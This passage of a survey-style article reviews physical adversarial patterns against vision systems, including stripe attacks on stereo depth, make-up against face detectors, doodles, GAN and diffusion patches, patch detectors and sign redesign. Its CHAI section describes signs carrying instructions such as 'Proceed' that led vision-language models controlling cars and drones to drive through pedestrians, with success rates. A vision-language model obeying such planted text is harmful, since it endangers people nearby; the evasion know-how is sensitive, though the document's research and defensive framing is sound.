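$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to the point, $B$ is the distance between the two lenses, $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels, and $d$ is the shift. *DepthVanish* (2025), a paper on adversarial patches for stereo systems, expresses the trouble with repeated patterns as

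$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

where $C$ is the cost of matching point $x$ at shift $d$ (a low cost means a good match), $s$ is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. If one shift fits well, so does every shift that differs from it by a multiple of the spacing.

For example, suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the lenses are 0.3 metres apart, and an obstacle stands 10 metres away. The correct shift is 30 pixels. If the obstacle has stripes spaced 10 pixels apart, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about as well as the correct one, and they correspond to distances of 15 metres and 7.5 metres.

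In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi announced that simple stripes can cause errors of this kind in practice. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team and two universities in Japan tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the same weakness in all of them. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

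The announcement gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the effect is. The team will present the study in November at a computer-security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. Rampazzi also points out that a fence or any other row of evenly spaced objects can have the same effect, even though nobody designed it to mislead a camera.

Repeating a pattern is not always enough to fool a stereo model. In *DepthVanish*, a model estimated that a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away, when its true distance was 7 metres. Earlier attacks had spread repeated noise over the whole image, but a patch leaves the rest of the scene intact, which may give the model enough reliable matches to resolve the ambiguity. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures, so that they formed a grid, made the attack much stronger.

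*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tries to make patches without adjusting pixels. Its digital evaluations identified "dense hollowness", "block repetition" and "non-blur" as the most important properties. The researchers then built patches with these properties from several textures and drove a small vehicle with stereo cameras towards them, stopping two metres away. A person could follow such a description, but writing it took systematic testing. Knowing that repetition confuses stereo matching gives a designer a good place to start, but it doesn't settle the details that determine whether a patch works.

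### Make-up against an older face detector

The artist Adam Harvey used a published description of the Viola–Jones face detector, which was then in wide use, to design CV Dazzle (2010), a set of hairstyles and make-up meant to hide a face from it. The detector compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles and doesn't use a deep network. It relies on regularities such as the eyes being darker than the cheeks below them. It applies many of these tests in stages and rejects an area of the image as soon as that area fails a stage.

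A designer can remove a contrast that the detector depends on by putting dark make-up on a cheek or hair across the bridge of the nose. Harvey knew which contrasts mattered and could run the detector on each design, so he did not have to search through millions of patterns.

However, the designs depend on that method. Later face detectors are neural networks that learn their own features from large collections of photographs, and Harvey has cautioned that his original looks were not made for them. CV Dazzle is therefore good evidence that people could design patterns against a detector with readable rules, but poor evidence about modern detectors.

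### Written labels

Some modern models can be misled by writing in a picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The attacker needs to know only that the model has learned to connect written words with objects. The attacker doesn't have to compute anything, and the choice of word is obvious. The written label also produces the specific error the attacker wants, which is usually much harder to achieve by hand.

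More recent work uses an instruction instead of a label. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink* (Ismail, 2026) reports on an attack called CHAI, from a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The team placed signs in front of systems that control cars and drones with vision-language models, which take both images and text. In one test, a sign reading "Proceed" led a driving model to go through a crossing where there were pedestrians.

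*Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come*, an article on the Italian motoring site MotorBox, reports that the attack worked in 95.5% of tests in which a drone tracked an object, 81.8% of driving tests and 68.1% of tests in which a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. The researchers used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, with different results. They also tested printed signs with a small robotic car. MotorBox cautions that cars now on sale use different and often more specialised vision systems. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

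The researchers altered the appearance of these signs to make the models more likely to follow them. The language made less difference than expected, and English, Chinese, Spanish and mixtures of languages worked about equally well. Colour and font had more influence. According to Ismail, "Proceed" in black on neon green did not mislead the driving model, but the same word in yellow on a darker green did, and the researchers do not know why.

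A person can therefore choose the words with confidence but be unable to predict which of two colour schemes will succeed. This supports a narrow version of the claim about prediction. It does not show that hand design is impossible, because someone could get past this difficulty by trying a few colours.

### Strokes found by a computer and redrawn by people

In the remaining cases, a computer searched for the pattern and people did some of the work afterwards. For *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) had a computer look for a few black pen strokes that would make a classifier misclassify a photograph, then asked people to copy the strokes freehand.

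Each stroke is a Bézier curve, a smooth line whose shape depends on a few control points. Nara and Matsui used four points per curve, and each point has two coordinates, so three curves take only 24 numbers. The computer adjusts the numbers to reduce

$$L = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \log f_s\big(\psi(X, V; t_b)\big) + \alpha \frac{\lVert \phi(V) \rVert_1}{HW}$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $V$ contains the control points, and $\psi$ draws the curves on the photograph after a small random distortion $t_b$. $f_s$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The last term is the fraction of the image that the strokes cover, weighted by $\alpha$. In it, $\phi(V)$ is the drawn doodle, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. The computer leaves this term out until the doodle works, then adds it to make the doodle smaller. The distortions simulate the errors a person would make when copying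 the doodle.

Twenty people aged 32 to 68 redrew the successful doodles, mostly in simple programs such as Microsoft Paint. Each of the two target classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, was tested with 400 photographs that it had originally classified correctly.

| Classifier | Curves | Successful when drawn by computer | Still successful when redrawn | Share that survived redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
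| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

Most of the doodles still worked after people redrew them, so people can copy at least some adversarial patterns, even freehand. When the researchers left out the random distortions that allowed for drawing errors, the computer found about as many doodles, but far fewer of them worked after redrawing. In many of the failures, a visualisation of the image areas that influenced the classifier differed sharply between the computer's doodle and the person's copy.

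The experiment counted any wrong answer as a success and did not include arbitrary strokes of the same size, so some of the errors may have come simply from covering part of the object. Of the doodles that people had successfully redrawn for one classifier, only 17% to 27% fooled the other, even with the random distortions.

Nara and Matsui then looked for rules in the doodles. For example, they found that drawing three small circles on a picture of a helicopter makes ResNet-50 classify it as an aeroplane, and that drawing a single line on a picture of a wrench makes it classify the wrench as an umbrella. They followed the rules to draw new doodles on other photographs, without further optimisation, and show several that worked. This goes beyond copying, because a person used one computed pattern to make a different one. The paper gives only selected examples and no success rate, so it does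 not establish how widely the rules apply.

### From a generated patch to a picture of a traffic light

A GAN can make it easier for people to get an idea from a computed pattern. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) wanted adversarial patterns that would help people understand the network under attack. Patches made by pixel optimisation helped little because they were full of fine detail but had no coherent objects.

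The researchers used BigGAN, a pretrained image generator. They searched for small changes to the signals inside the generator that would produce a patch that made a classifier output a chosen class. The search averaged over many photographs, positions and distortions, and a smoothness penalty discouraged fine detail. When the aim was to make the classifier label bees as flies, the patches contained coloured circles.

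Casper and colleagues then searched the patches by eye for shapes that resembled real objects, pasted ordinary photographs of those objects into pictures of the original class, and ran the classifier. The coloured circles suggested a traffic light. The classifier had correctly labelled one picture "bee" with 55% confidence, but after the researchers pasted in the traffic light, it labelled the picture "fly" with 97% confidence.

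Probably nobody would think of using a traffic light without seeing the generated patches. The obvious approach, pasting in a natural image of the class that the attacker wants, gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24% across many randomly chosen target classes.

The researchers call their test a proof of concept. They report four such attacks, and for three of them they limited themselves to ten natural pictures. They tested each attack on 50 photographs but show results only for the six where confidence in the target class rose most. So a person could turn a computed pattern into a new attack within a few attempts, but the evidence does not show how often the method would succeed.

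The patches also worked well as attacks. In a comparison of seven methods, pixel optimisation was the weakest, although it has usually been stronger than searching a generator in tests on person detectors. The way the patches were selected may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues kept only patches that the classifier did not assign to the target class when they were shown alone, which would exclude the most direct kind of attack, a patch that the network classifies as an extreme example of the target.

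The generator helped people design patterns by hand because it restricted the search to images with parts they could name and replace with real objects. This restriction often weakens a GAN patch, but it can also make the patch a better source of ideas.

### Causes that can be put into words

Hand design worked in these cases because someone could describe the weakness in words, which told a person what to draw without listing the value of every pixel. Repeated stripes match in many places, a label supplies a word that the model has learned to connect with an object, and dark make-up removes a contrast that a detector requires.

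Schrodi and colleagues explained why stripes confuse FlowNetC, and their explanation correctly predicted that a wider opening would help. By contrast, the rule about helicopters and circles does not explain why the error occurs. People can still use it to draw a new doodle, but it is little help in predicting which photographs or classifiers the doodle will work on.

The optical-flow networks also had a weakness whose cause Schrodi and colleagues had not found. Small changes spread over every pixel of the image greatly increased the errors of all the networks, including the repaired FlowNetC. The researchers computed these changes by following the gradient. People could design patterns by hand only for the weakness they understood.

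None of these examples is a hand-designed pattern that hides a person from a modern person detector or makes a face recogniser misidentify someone as a chosen individual. The argument against designing patterns by hand still largely holds for those two tasks.

When people can explain why a pattern fools a system, they can also fix the system more easily. The University of Florida team changed the conventional stereo software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to those patterns. Written signs may be harder to deal with this way, because a car that ignored all writing would also miss the road signs it should obey.

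## Whether people or defensive software notice the patterns

A pattern that misleads a model can still fail if a guard spots it, or if other software finds it and blocks it out. Some attackers can ignore this risk, such as Sharif and colleagues' example of someone who uses adversarial spectacles to unlock a phone. At an airport, though, staff may be monitoring the face-recognition system, and strange-looking frames could draw their attention to the wearer.

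### What "natural" means

Researchers can measure how visible a subtle digital perturbation is by how far it changes each pixel. This doesn't work for a printed patch, which replaces part of the scene outright. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey*, therefore set a looser standard for physical attacks, which is that the pattern should be "perceptible but not conspicuous". They write it as

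$$\lVert x_{adv} \rVert_{\aleph} < \varepsilon$$

Here $x_{adv}$ is the image that reaches the model, including the pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The bars with the subscript $\aleph$ stand for a measure of how suspicious the image looks to people, though nobody has a formula for it.

This is why naturalness suits a GAN, which learns from examples instead. Sharif and colleagues argue that the same approach works in principle for any requirement that a set of examples can describe. The kind of naturalness the generator learns depends on the examples. Sharif and colleagues trained their discriminator only on pictures of frames, so it learned whether frames look real by themselves. The discriminator in PS-GAN compared whole traffic signs with and without a patch, so its standard for naturalness included the patch's surroundings.

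A pattern can look natural on its own, look normal in its setting, or go unnoticed by someone who isn't searching for it, and it may do one without the others. A photograph of a dog looks natural on its own and normal on a T-shirt, but odd on a stop sign. A scrawl in marker pen doesn't look like a natural picture, but it looks normal on a sign in a city full of graffiti. A loud Hawaiian shirt catches the eye without making anyone suspicious.

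### What people made of the patterns

Sharif and colleagues ran the largest of the user studies. They recruited 301 people in the United States and told them the researchers were developing an algorithm for designing spectacles. Each person saw 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones in random order, and labelled each as real or generated by an algorithm. The frames differed only in colouring.

| Frames | Labelled "real" |
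|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| GAN, digital attacks | 49% |
| GAN, printed attacks | 45% |
| GAN, digital attacks that also fool an attack detector | 43% |
| GAN, digital dodging with frames that suit many people | 38% |
| Pixel optimisation (2016 method), printed attacks | 34% |
| Pixel optimisation, digital attacks | 31% |
| Pixel optimisation with limited colour changes, digital attacks | 30% |

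People judged even the real designs to be real only 61% of the time, probably because they knew that an algorithm had made some of the frames and saw all of them as flat pictures. The researchers therefore counted adversarial frames as inconspicuous if people called them real about as often as the real ones. On average, people called the GAN frames real 47% of the time, too rarely to meet that standard, but clearly more often than the frames from pixel optimisation. Limiting the colour changes, the obvious way to make an optimised pattern less garish, did not help.

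Real frames passed 61% of the time and GAN frames 47%, so real frames were about 1.3 times as likely to pass. The paper describes them as 1.71 times as likely, but that figure is the ratio of the odds.

An attacker can choose a design that is more convincing than average. The most convincing 26% of the GAN frames for digital attacks passed as real more than 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the real designs. For printed attacks, 14% of the frames reached that level. The chosen design would also have to fool the recogniser, and the researchers printed the frames that fooled it best.

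This study measured whether frames look natural on their own. Participants didn't see them on a face and were looking for fakes, so an unsuspecting person might be easier to fool. But participants saw only flat pictures, and the printed version, which was glossy paper stuck to a 3D-printed frame, might be easier to notice.

Hu and colleagues ran two smaller surveys of their dog patches, each with a separate group of 24 people. In one, people looked at three GAN patches and 12 patches from two earlier attacks, and voted for every patch that looked natural. Two of the GAN patches got votes from 66.7% and 75.0% of the group, compared with 8.3% for a patch by Thys and colleagues and 50.0% for one from the other earlier attack. The other survey mixed six GAN patches with six real pictures. A photograph of a real dog got all 24 votes, while the GAN patch published beside it got 15, or 62.5%.

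Each score is for a single example, and the scores are rough because so few people took part. The gap between 50.0% and 66.7% is only four votes, but the gap between 8.3% and either GAN patch's score is much less likely to be due to chance.

The GAN patches did far worse when a rival team tested them. Lin and colleagues showed 114 people a series of patches and asked whether each looked natural. Their own diffusion patch scored 69.29%, a GAN patch by Hu and colleagues 14.03%, and the pixel-optimised patch by Thys and colleagues 2.63%. A real image scored 99.99%. The patch scores match 79, 16 and 3 votes out of 114, so each score evidently comes from one picture. The patch by Hu and colleagues that scored 66.7% also got 16 votes, but from 24 people.

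Differences between the example patches may explain much of this disagreement. The instructions may have mattered too, since Lin and colleagues first showed people examples of what they meant by a natural patch. In the second half of the survey, people saw one diffusion patch and one GAN patch made for the same detector and picked the more natural one. They chose the diffusion patch 80.8% of the time on average, ranging from 64.0% to 93.0% across six detectors. A direct choice depends less on each person's standard for calling a patch natural, so this is better evidence that diffusion patches look more natural than the GAN patches of 2021.

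All these studies showed people the patterns in isolation. The earlier survey that included PS-GAN's patches came closer to testing patterns in their setting, because participants judged whole images. But participants reported patches in some untouched images, which suggests that they were searching for them. None of the studies tested whether a guard or passer-by with no reason to be suspicious would notice the patterns.

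### Why patch detectors miss natural patterns

Defensive software can look for the pattern before the main model processes the image. In *NAPGuard* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues divide these patch detectors into two groups. Image-analysis methods measure properties that tend to be unusual in a patch, such as steep changes between neighbouring pixels. Model-assisted methods use a second neural network trained on images containing patches. Some early detectors reported only that an image contained a patch. Later ones also locate it, so that other software can cover it before the main model runs.

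Pixel optimisation tends to produce patterns full of fine, high-contrast detail that the surrounding scene lacks. An image-analysis method can detect this detail directly, and a network trained on noisy patches can learn to associate it with attacks. Wu and colleagues compared the fine detail in images and found that those with GAN patches resembled clean photographs more closely than those with pixel-optimised patches did.

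Lin and colleagues tested the patterns against Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence that marks out the patch and removes it before the object detector runs. The table gives YOLOv2's mean average precision (mAP), so a higher figure means the defence worked better.

| Patch | YOLOv2 alone | YOLOv2 with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel optimisation (Thys and colleagues) | 2.68% | 24.53% |
| GAN (Hu and colleagues) | 12.06% | 16.32% |
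| Diffusion (Lin and colleagues) | 11.62% | 11.62% |

The pixel-optimised patch was by far the strongest of the three attacks without the SAC defence, but the weakest with it. It can therefore be worth giving up some strength for a natural appearance when the target has a defence, although even the pixel-optimised patch remained quite effective against SAC.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe trying to fix this by training SAC on natural patches. They made 1,000 diffusion patches, pasted one at random onto each of 10,000 photographs, and trained SAC further on these images. They report that their attack became slightly weaker but still got past the defence. The appendix also includes examples in which SAC finds and removes a GAN patch, but the small rise in the table, from 12.06% to 16.32%, suggests that such cases were not typical.

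### A detector designed for natural patches

Wu and colleagues had much more success. They retrained YOLOv5, an ordinary object detector, to recognise a single class, "patch". For this they assembled 9,266 images containing 25 different adversarial patches from eight published methods. Fifteen of the patches look natural, including nine by Hu and colleagues and three by Lin and colleagues.

NAPGuard adds two steps to this basic detector. During training, the computer makes a sharpened copy of every image:

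$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$$

The term $\nabla^2 x$ measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes around a pixel. In a single row of pixels, it is the sum of a pixel's two neighbours minus twice the pixel itself. In a row with the values 10, 10, 20, 20, the term is 10 + 20 − 20 = 10 for the second pixel and 10 + 20 − 40 = −10 for the third. Subtracting each term from its pixel turns the two middle values into 0 and 30, so the step between them grows from 10 to 30.

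Sharpening brings out fine detail across the whole scene, so a noisy patch no longer stands out from its surroundings. The training then reduces

$$L = (1 - \alpha) L_d + \alpha L_a + \beta L_p$$

where $L_d$ and $L_a$ are the detector's errors on the normal and sharpened images, and $L_p$ is the difference between the network's internal signals for the two. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.4 and 10. The aim is to make the network learn signs of a patch that remain when the contrast with the background has gone.

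The other step happens when the finished detector examines a new image. The computer removes the fine detail from a copy of the image, uses that copy to find areas likely to be rich in natural features, and blurs those areas in the original. This should make adversarial detail elsewhere easier to find.

The next table gives average precision for finding the patches, so a higher score again means a better defence. "Basic detector" is the retrained YOLOv5 without the two additional steps. LGS is an image-analysis method based on steep changes between pixels, and Ad-YOLO is an object detector that learns "patch" as an extra class.

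| Defence | Pixel-optimised patch (Thys and colleagues) | GAN patches (Hu and colleagues) | Diffusion patches (Lin and colleagues) | All types mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 8.33% | 4.09% | 6.38% | 5.71% |
| SAC | 5.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 20.31% |
| Ad-YOLO | 47.69% | 34.04% | 40.51% | 54.88% |
| Basic detector | 87.83% | 68.00% | 54.48% | 76.84% |
| NAPGuard | 96.95% | 88.27% | 98.66% | 92.24% |

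NAPGuard outperforms the older defences partly because of differences in training. Wu and colleagues trained NAPGuard, the basic detector and Ad-YOLO on their new collection, but left SAC with its original training because it needs images with every patch pixel marked. They also had to convert SAC's outlines into boxes to score them. SAC and LGS did badly even on the pixel-optimised patch, so the natural appearance of other patches cannot be the only reason for their low scores.

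The fairest comparison is with the basic detector. NAPGuard raised the average score for the collection's three natural-patch methods from about 53% to 91%. Nearly all of this gain came from sharpening the training images. Across all types of patch, that step alone raised the score from 76.84% to 91.89%, and the blurring step added only 0.35 points.

These results conflict with what Lin and colleagues found when they retrained SAC, and suggest that natural patches contain something a detector can learn to find. But the collection has only three diffusion patches, a narrow basis for a score of 98.66%. Wu and colleagues also worked with digital images and left tests in real scenes for later.

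### When the attacker knows about the detector

Every patch in that collection comes from earlier published work, so nobody designed them to evade NAPGuard. An attacker who knows about a detector can add it to the models that the pattern must fool. A high score on published patches would not show that a newer detector can catch patches designed to evade it.

Sharif and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They trained a small network to detect adversarial photographs from a face recogniser's internal signals, using 20 photographs of each of 170 people and an adversarial version of every photograph. On photographs of 20 new people, it detected every adversarial image and raised no false alarms.

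The researchers then trained their spectacle generator against the recogniser and the detector together. In digital tests, dodging succeeded every time on both the 10-person and the 143-person network. Impersonation succeeded every time on the smaller network and 90% of the time on the larger one, compared with 88% without the detector. The detector, which had looked perfect, therefore gave essentially no protection. However, the attackers could measure its responses directly during training, so the result doesn't cover a detector they know nothing about.

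People labelled the frames that fooled the detector as real 43% of the time, compared with 49% for the other GAN frames in digital attacks. Each extra requirement leaves the generator fewer designs to choose from, so the frames look somewhat less realistic. A detector may therefore be more useful where a person is also watching, though a six-point drop would not help that person much.

### Training on generated examples

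A defender can also use a generator to produce training images for the model under attack. Sharif and colleagues, for example, used ordinary generated spectacles to train their recognisers. For the two large networks, they added two copies of each photograph with generated frames. Adding images did not help the two compact networks until the researchers also gave them an extra layer. They eventually used 10 extra images per photograph for one compact network and 100 for the other.

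Training the networks on harmless frames mainly required extra images and training, with little apparent loss of accuracy. But the adversarial spectacles still fooled these networks, because a network can't learn much from harmless frames about frames made to mislead it.

Training the classifier on adversarial images is a more promising defence. Sharif and colleagues point out that their generator can supply varied examples, and that the 5,004 misread digits from their handwriting experiment would enlarge the training set by almost 10%. These digits were nearly as varied as real ones. Two adversarial images of the same digit were 8.34 units apart on average, compared with 9.25 for the original training images. The researchers did not test whether training on the adversarial digits would make the classifier more robust. They also warn that many defences of this kind work only against the type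 of change used in training, so a model trained to resist faint perturbations may still be fooled by a patch.

### Redesigning the traffic signs

Traffic signs give a defender another option, because some authority decides what they look like. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, searched for sign designs that are harder to attack. They treated the design and the model as one problem:

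$$\min_{S, F} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(F(x + \delta), y)\right]$$

$S$ is the set of sign designs, $F$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image of a sign and $y$ is its correct label. The inner part finds the most harmful attack $\delta$, and the outer part adjusts both the signs and the classifier to reduce that harm. Ordinary training on adversarial images adjusts only the classifier.

The researchers kept each sign's outer shape, which has a meaning of its own, and changed the symbol inside and its colour. They collected five alternative symbols for each of seven signs and kept whichever gave the most robust classifier. For the colours, they used the gradient, as an attacker would, but moved each colour in the direction that reduced the classifier's error.

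They tested the redesigned signs with an attack that places four coloured stickers where they do the most damage, covering about 5% of the image. Under attack, a classifier trained on adversarial patches was right 67.53% of the time with the original signs and 83.86% with the redesigned ones, which halves the error rate. Accuracy without an attack also rose slightly, from 95.81% to 97.11%. The attack had full access to the classifier's weights, so these figures, unlike NAPGuard's, account for an attacker who knows the defence.

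Most of the improvement came from the colours, which raises the question of whether a defender could choose them by hand. Shua and colleagues noticed that the search favoured extreme colours, so they tried a simple rule that a person could follow, giving each of the seven symbols a different extreme colour. This did worse than the computed colours, and worse even than changing only the symbols.

To check that people could still read the signs, the researchers gave 14 multiple-choice questions to 118 people and analysed the answers of 108. Each person saw only one version of the signs. Average accuracy was 94% for the original signs and 93% for those redesigned to resist patches, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 90% for signs redesigned to resist faint changes across the whole image. Everyone saw a key to the signs first, so the study doesn't show how well a driver would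 read an unfamiliar symbol at speed.

The experiments used computer-generated images of seven signs and no printed stickers. Adopting such a design would mean replacing signs on the road and retraining the systems that read them, with old and new signs in use together during the change. The approach also depends on somebody controlling the object's appearance, as is the case with traffic signs and number plates. Nobody can redesign faces or the clothes people wear in the street.

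## Whether the patterns work on real cameras and unfamiliar models

In most of the results so far, researchers pasted patterns into digital photographs, often to fool the same model they had used to make the patterns. Someone wearing a printed pattern cannot choose the camera's angle and may know nothing about the software behind it. Researchers have tested patterns in four kinds of setting, and a success means something different in each.

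| Test | What a success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers paste the pattern into photographs | The pixels mislead that model | Whether the effect survives printing, a camera and a change of angle |
| Researchers print the pattern and film it | The effect survives printing and filming in those conditions | Other distances, lighting and models, and whether the error would matter to a larger system |
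| A complete system, such as a small vehicle, responds to the pattern | The error gets past the system's other software and changes what it does | Whether a different system would make the same mistake |
| A commercial product responds to the pattern | The attack works on something people actually use | Other products, and later versions of the same one |

Failures are harder to interpret in complete systems and commercial products, because researchers often can't see which part of the system stopped the attack.

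### A shirt at two metres

Hu and colleagues printed one of their GAN patches on a T-shirt, at 40 by 30 centimetres. They filmed the wearer next to someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera, while both stepped back and forth and from side to side. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of appearances in which it found the person.

| Setting | Ordinary shirt | Adversarial shirt |
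|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 100% | 23.80% |
| Living room | 100% | 24.49% |
| Hallway | 100% | 38.46% |
| Balcony | 100% | 44.33% |
| Grass field | 100% | 43.14% |

The printed patch still worked despite folds in the cloth and small movements, though less well outdoors. But the videos tested only one patch at one distance, against YOLOv4-tiny, the detector the team had used to make the patch. The team also didn't film a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog for comparison. Some of the drop in the detector's score may therefore come from covering the chest with a large picture, since plain grey and white patches also lowered the score considerably in the digital tests.

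Even in the laboratory, the detector found the wearer about a quarter of the time. An alarm triggered by a single detection would probably still go off within seconds, because video gives the detector many chances to find the wearer.

Hu's team tested the effect of patch size only digitally. The next table gives YOLOv4-tiny's average precision for patches of different sizes relative to the person. The last two rows separate people by how much of the image they fill.

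| People counted | Scale 0.05 | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.15 | Scale 0.2 | Scale 0.25 | Scale 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.04% | 74.60% | 36.82% | 17.27% | 5.92% | 1.64% |
| Filling up to 20% of the image | 94.82% | 75.48% | 36.50% | 16.91% | 5.39% | 1.41% |
| Filling more than 20% | 100% | 55.17% | 44.83% | 27.59% | 21.98% | 13.50% |

A patch at scale 0.3 hides almost everyone, but one at 0.05 hides almost nobody, so an attacker can't expect a patch as small as a discreet badge to work. The researchers conclude that people who fill more of the image are harder to hide, which holds at most patch scales but not at 0.1.

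This test doesn't show what happens as a person walks away from a camera. The patch and the body then shrink together in the image, so the patch's scale relative to the body stays the same, but the camera records the pattern with fewer pixels and more blur.

### Stop signs and a small car

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues measured the effect of distance in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (2026). They used a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle with a front camera and an onboard computer, and made their patches with the same kind of BigGAN search that Hu's team used.

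Public pictures of traffic signs look different from the view through the car's camera, so the researchers built their own training set. They photographed backgrounds with that camera, corrected the lens distortion and pasted in signs from a German collection at random positions and sizes. They matched each sign to a background of similar brightness, then put the distortion back. They trained two versions of the YOLOv5 detector on these images. They used the larger one to make the patches and ran the smaller one on the car, so the patches also had to transfer between two closely related models.

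The team printed a peacock, a dog and a bear, and also tested plain white and black squares. They fixed each patch to a stop sign in three positions and three sizes, with the camera at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. At the shortest distance, the small, medium and large patches covered about 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2% of the camera's image. For each arrangement, they averaged the detector's confidence in "stop sign" over 15 seconds. The table gives the change in confidence with the large patches, averaged over the three positions.

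| Distance | Confidence with no patch | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.779 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.359 | −0.323 | −0.358 |
| 0.38 m | 0.711 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 | −0.307 | −0.301 |
| 0.45 m | 0.851 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 | −0.147 | −0.142 |
| 0.60 m | 0.786 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 | −0.041 | −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | 0.899 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 |

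At 0.30 metres, the GAN patches lowered confidence by about 0.35 on average and the plain squares by about 0.25. Covering part of the sign could therefore account for most of the GAN patches' effect. At 0.60 and 0.90 metres, the plain squares lowered confidence more on average than the GAN patches did.

The small patches give the best evidence that the pattern itself matters. At 0.30 metres, the small bear lowered confidence by 0.223, the peacock by 0.178 and the dog by 0.128, while the plain squares of the same size did not lower it. But with the sign eight centimetres further back, none of the small patches changed confidence by more than 0.036.

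The lowest average confidence in any arrangement was about 0.40. The detector's threshold determines whether that counts as a missed sign, and D'Urso and colleagues report the average confidence instead of how often the detector missed the sign. The car and the sign stood still throughout, and the detections did not control the brakes, so the experiment is closer to filming a printed patch than to testing a complete vehicle. The team plans a later test in which detections trigger the brakes. In the earlier PhysGAN trial, a human driver followed the computed steering errors, so neither experiment shows a vehicle acting on its own in response to a GAN pattern.

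### Objects beside the patch

A shirt or sticker covers part of what it is meant to hide. A patch that also hid nearby objects would be a more serious threat, because an attacker could leave it in a scene without touching the target. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner tested this digitally on the detector YOLOv3.

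The first test used a single street photograph, 416 pixels square. A pixel-optimised patch 100 pixels wide removed every detection in it. Searching BigGAN for a picture of a daisy to use as the patch instead tended to turn the whole picture black, although the black patch still hid a person to its left from the detector. Randomly varying the patch's brightness and contrast during the search kept the flower visible.

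The researchers then made universal patches, using 1,101 photographs to optimise them and 45 others to test them.

| Patch | mAP, all classes | Average precision, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% |
| Black square | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Six GAN patches | 3.8% to 4.4% | 32.0% to 46.0% |
| Pixel-optimised | 3.4% | 28.4% |

The overall mAP is nearly useless here, because a black square lowers it as much as an adversarial pattern does. The scores for people distinguish the patches better: the black square lowered them by about 25 points and the GAN patches by between 34 and 48. Each patch sat at a fixed position in the image and would have completely covered some people, which may explain much of the black square's effect. The larger drop with the GAN patches suggests that they also disrupted detections nearby, but the test used only 45 digital photographs and nobody printed the patches.

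### Angle and distance

A single success rate can hide large differences between camera positions. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, therefore measure a patch's "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions in which it works:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is one viewing condition, such as a particular distance and angle, and $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions tested. The value $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds in that condition and 0 if it fails.

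To find the conditions under which the patch works, the researchers photograph a real scene from many positions and build a 3D computer model from the photographs. They attach the patch to an object in the model and render the scene from new viewpoints. The usual shortcut, stretching a flat patch and pasting it onto the picture, can make the pattern far more visible than it would be on a real surface seen from the side.

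Yuan and Zhang tested both methods against printed patches meant to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. They put the patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 305 viewpoints on average.

| Distance | Angle from the front | Success when printed | Prediction from pasting | Prediction from *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
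| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
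| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

When the camera was close to the object, the attack succeeded in most photographs taken from the front but almost none taken from the side. Digital pasting predicted a 60% success rate for the steepest of these close views, which was far too high. At one to three metres, however, the steepest views had the highest success rate of all. The team used only seven objects, so this may reflect which ones they photographed from those positions.

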